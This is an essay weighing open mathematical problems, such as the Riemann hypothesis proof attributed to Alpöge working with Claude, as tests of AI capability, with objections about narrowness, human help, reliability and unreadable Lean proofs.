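OpenAI's October release is more informative because the company disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000 problems. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, about half of the release's 722 manuscripts were unverified when they appeared. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, each presenting a solution to a central problem. Some mistakes may be repairable, and the reviewer did not use a formal proof checker. Still, an informal manuscript is much weaker evidence than a proof in Lean.

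Human help is harder to measure than the number of attempts. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came from Alpöge's work with Claude Fable 5 in July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. Choosing a problem that is important and within reach takes judgement, even if the person who chooses it does nothing else.

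Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, while Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, and the Riemann proof is better evidence of the most that a model and an expert have achieved together. Comparing Claude's failure in August with its success in November doesn't isolate the effect of expert help, because by November OpenAI had published the result that starts Alpöge's timeline, and Claude itself may have improved. A fair experiment would give the same version of Claude the same starting material, once with Alpöge and once without, and record every suggestion.

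### The case for open problems as the best test

Supporters of using open problems as tests can point out that a well-chosen one nearly rules out accidental success. If specialists have worked on it for decades, the statement is correct and no general-purpose solver can settle it, then a proof must contain something that people had not managed to find. The tester also doesn't need to know the answer in advance or be as capable as the subject.

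The standard is also public. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The Lean proof was far longer, yet volunteers certified it in a day without anyone having to trust Anthropic.

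Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. It was the problem they had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This makes it much less convincing to say that AI was just solving whichever famous problems happened to be easier for it, as a sceptic could reasonably have suggested after earlier successes. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

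Yudkowsky also expects the methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. The proof is only modest evidence for this prediction about other tasks. A solver can check whether a step is valid in Lean within minutes, while an experiment in another field may take months and give an ambiguous result.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that mathematics is a single field, so a machine that only proves theorems might be as narrow as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else. Supporters can reply that mathematics is far broader than chess. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and OpenAI's announcement of October 26 covered harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum physics.

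That reply shows breadth within mathematics, but all these results are proofs. Even within mathematics, Jin and colleagues found substantive AI use in 11.7 percent of combinatorics papers but only 1.9 percent of quantum algebra papers, although this may partly reflect mathematicians' habits. A proof gives hardly any evidence about whether its solver can tell if a witness is lying or navigate an unfamiliar town. The objection seems right, and the remedy is to combine open problems with tests of other abilities.

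Another objection is that nearly all intelligent beings would fail. No human ever proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, so even Gauss would have scored no better than an object with no intelligence. But passing a test can be strong evidence of intelligence even if failing it is almost no evidence against it. Suppose that one intelligent being in a billion would find a proof, and that blind search would find one once in 10^100 attempts. A pass then favours intelligence by 10^91 to 1, while a failure favours blind search by only about 1.000000001 to 1, so the tester should draw no conclusion from a failure.

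This reply justifies using open problems to recognise exceptional ability, but not to compare ordinary people, animals or most machines. To compare them, a tester needs problems that some of them can solve.

The objection about reliability is stronger. A solver that succeeds only 5 percent of the time could still succeed on its first attempt, so one success doesn't rule out a rate that low. The obvious response is to repeat the test, as Epoch AI did with problems in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. For the Riemann hypothesis, researchers could give an earlier version of Claude, with no access to the proof, the same material that Alpöge had on October 6. They could also ask an outsider to choose the next problem and announce it before anyone starts. Either test would take much more work than relying on a press release, but would give better evidence of how often the solver succeeds.

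Some mathematicians will also say that a proof nobody understands is a poor sign of intelligence. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Terence Tao places it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. A supporter can answer that the objective was to prove the theorem, and that a tester who also wants an explanation should ask for one. Warren Smith comes close to doing so by limiting a proof to 200 pages. The problem is still unsolved by that standard, though Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow.
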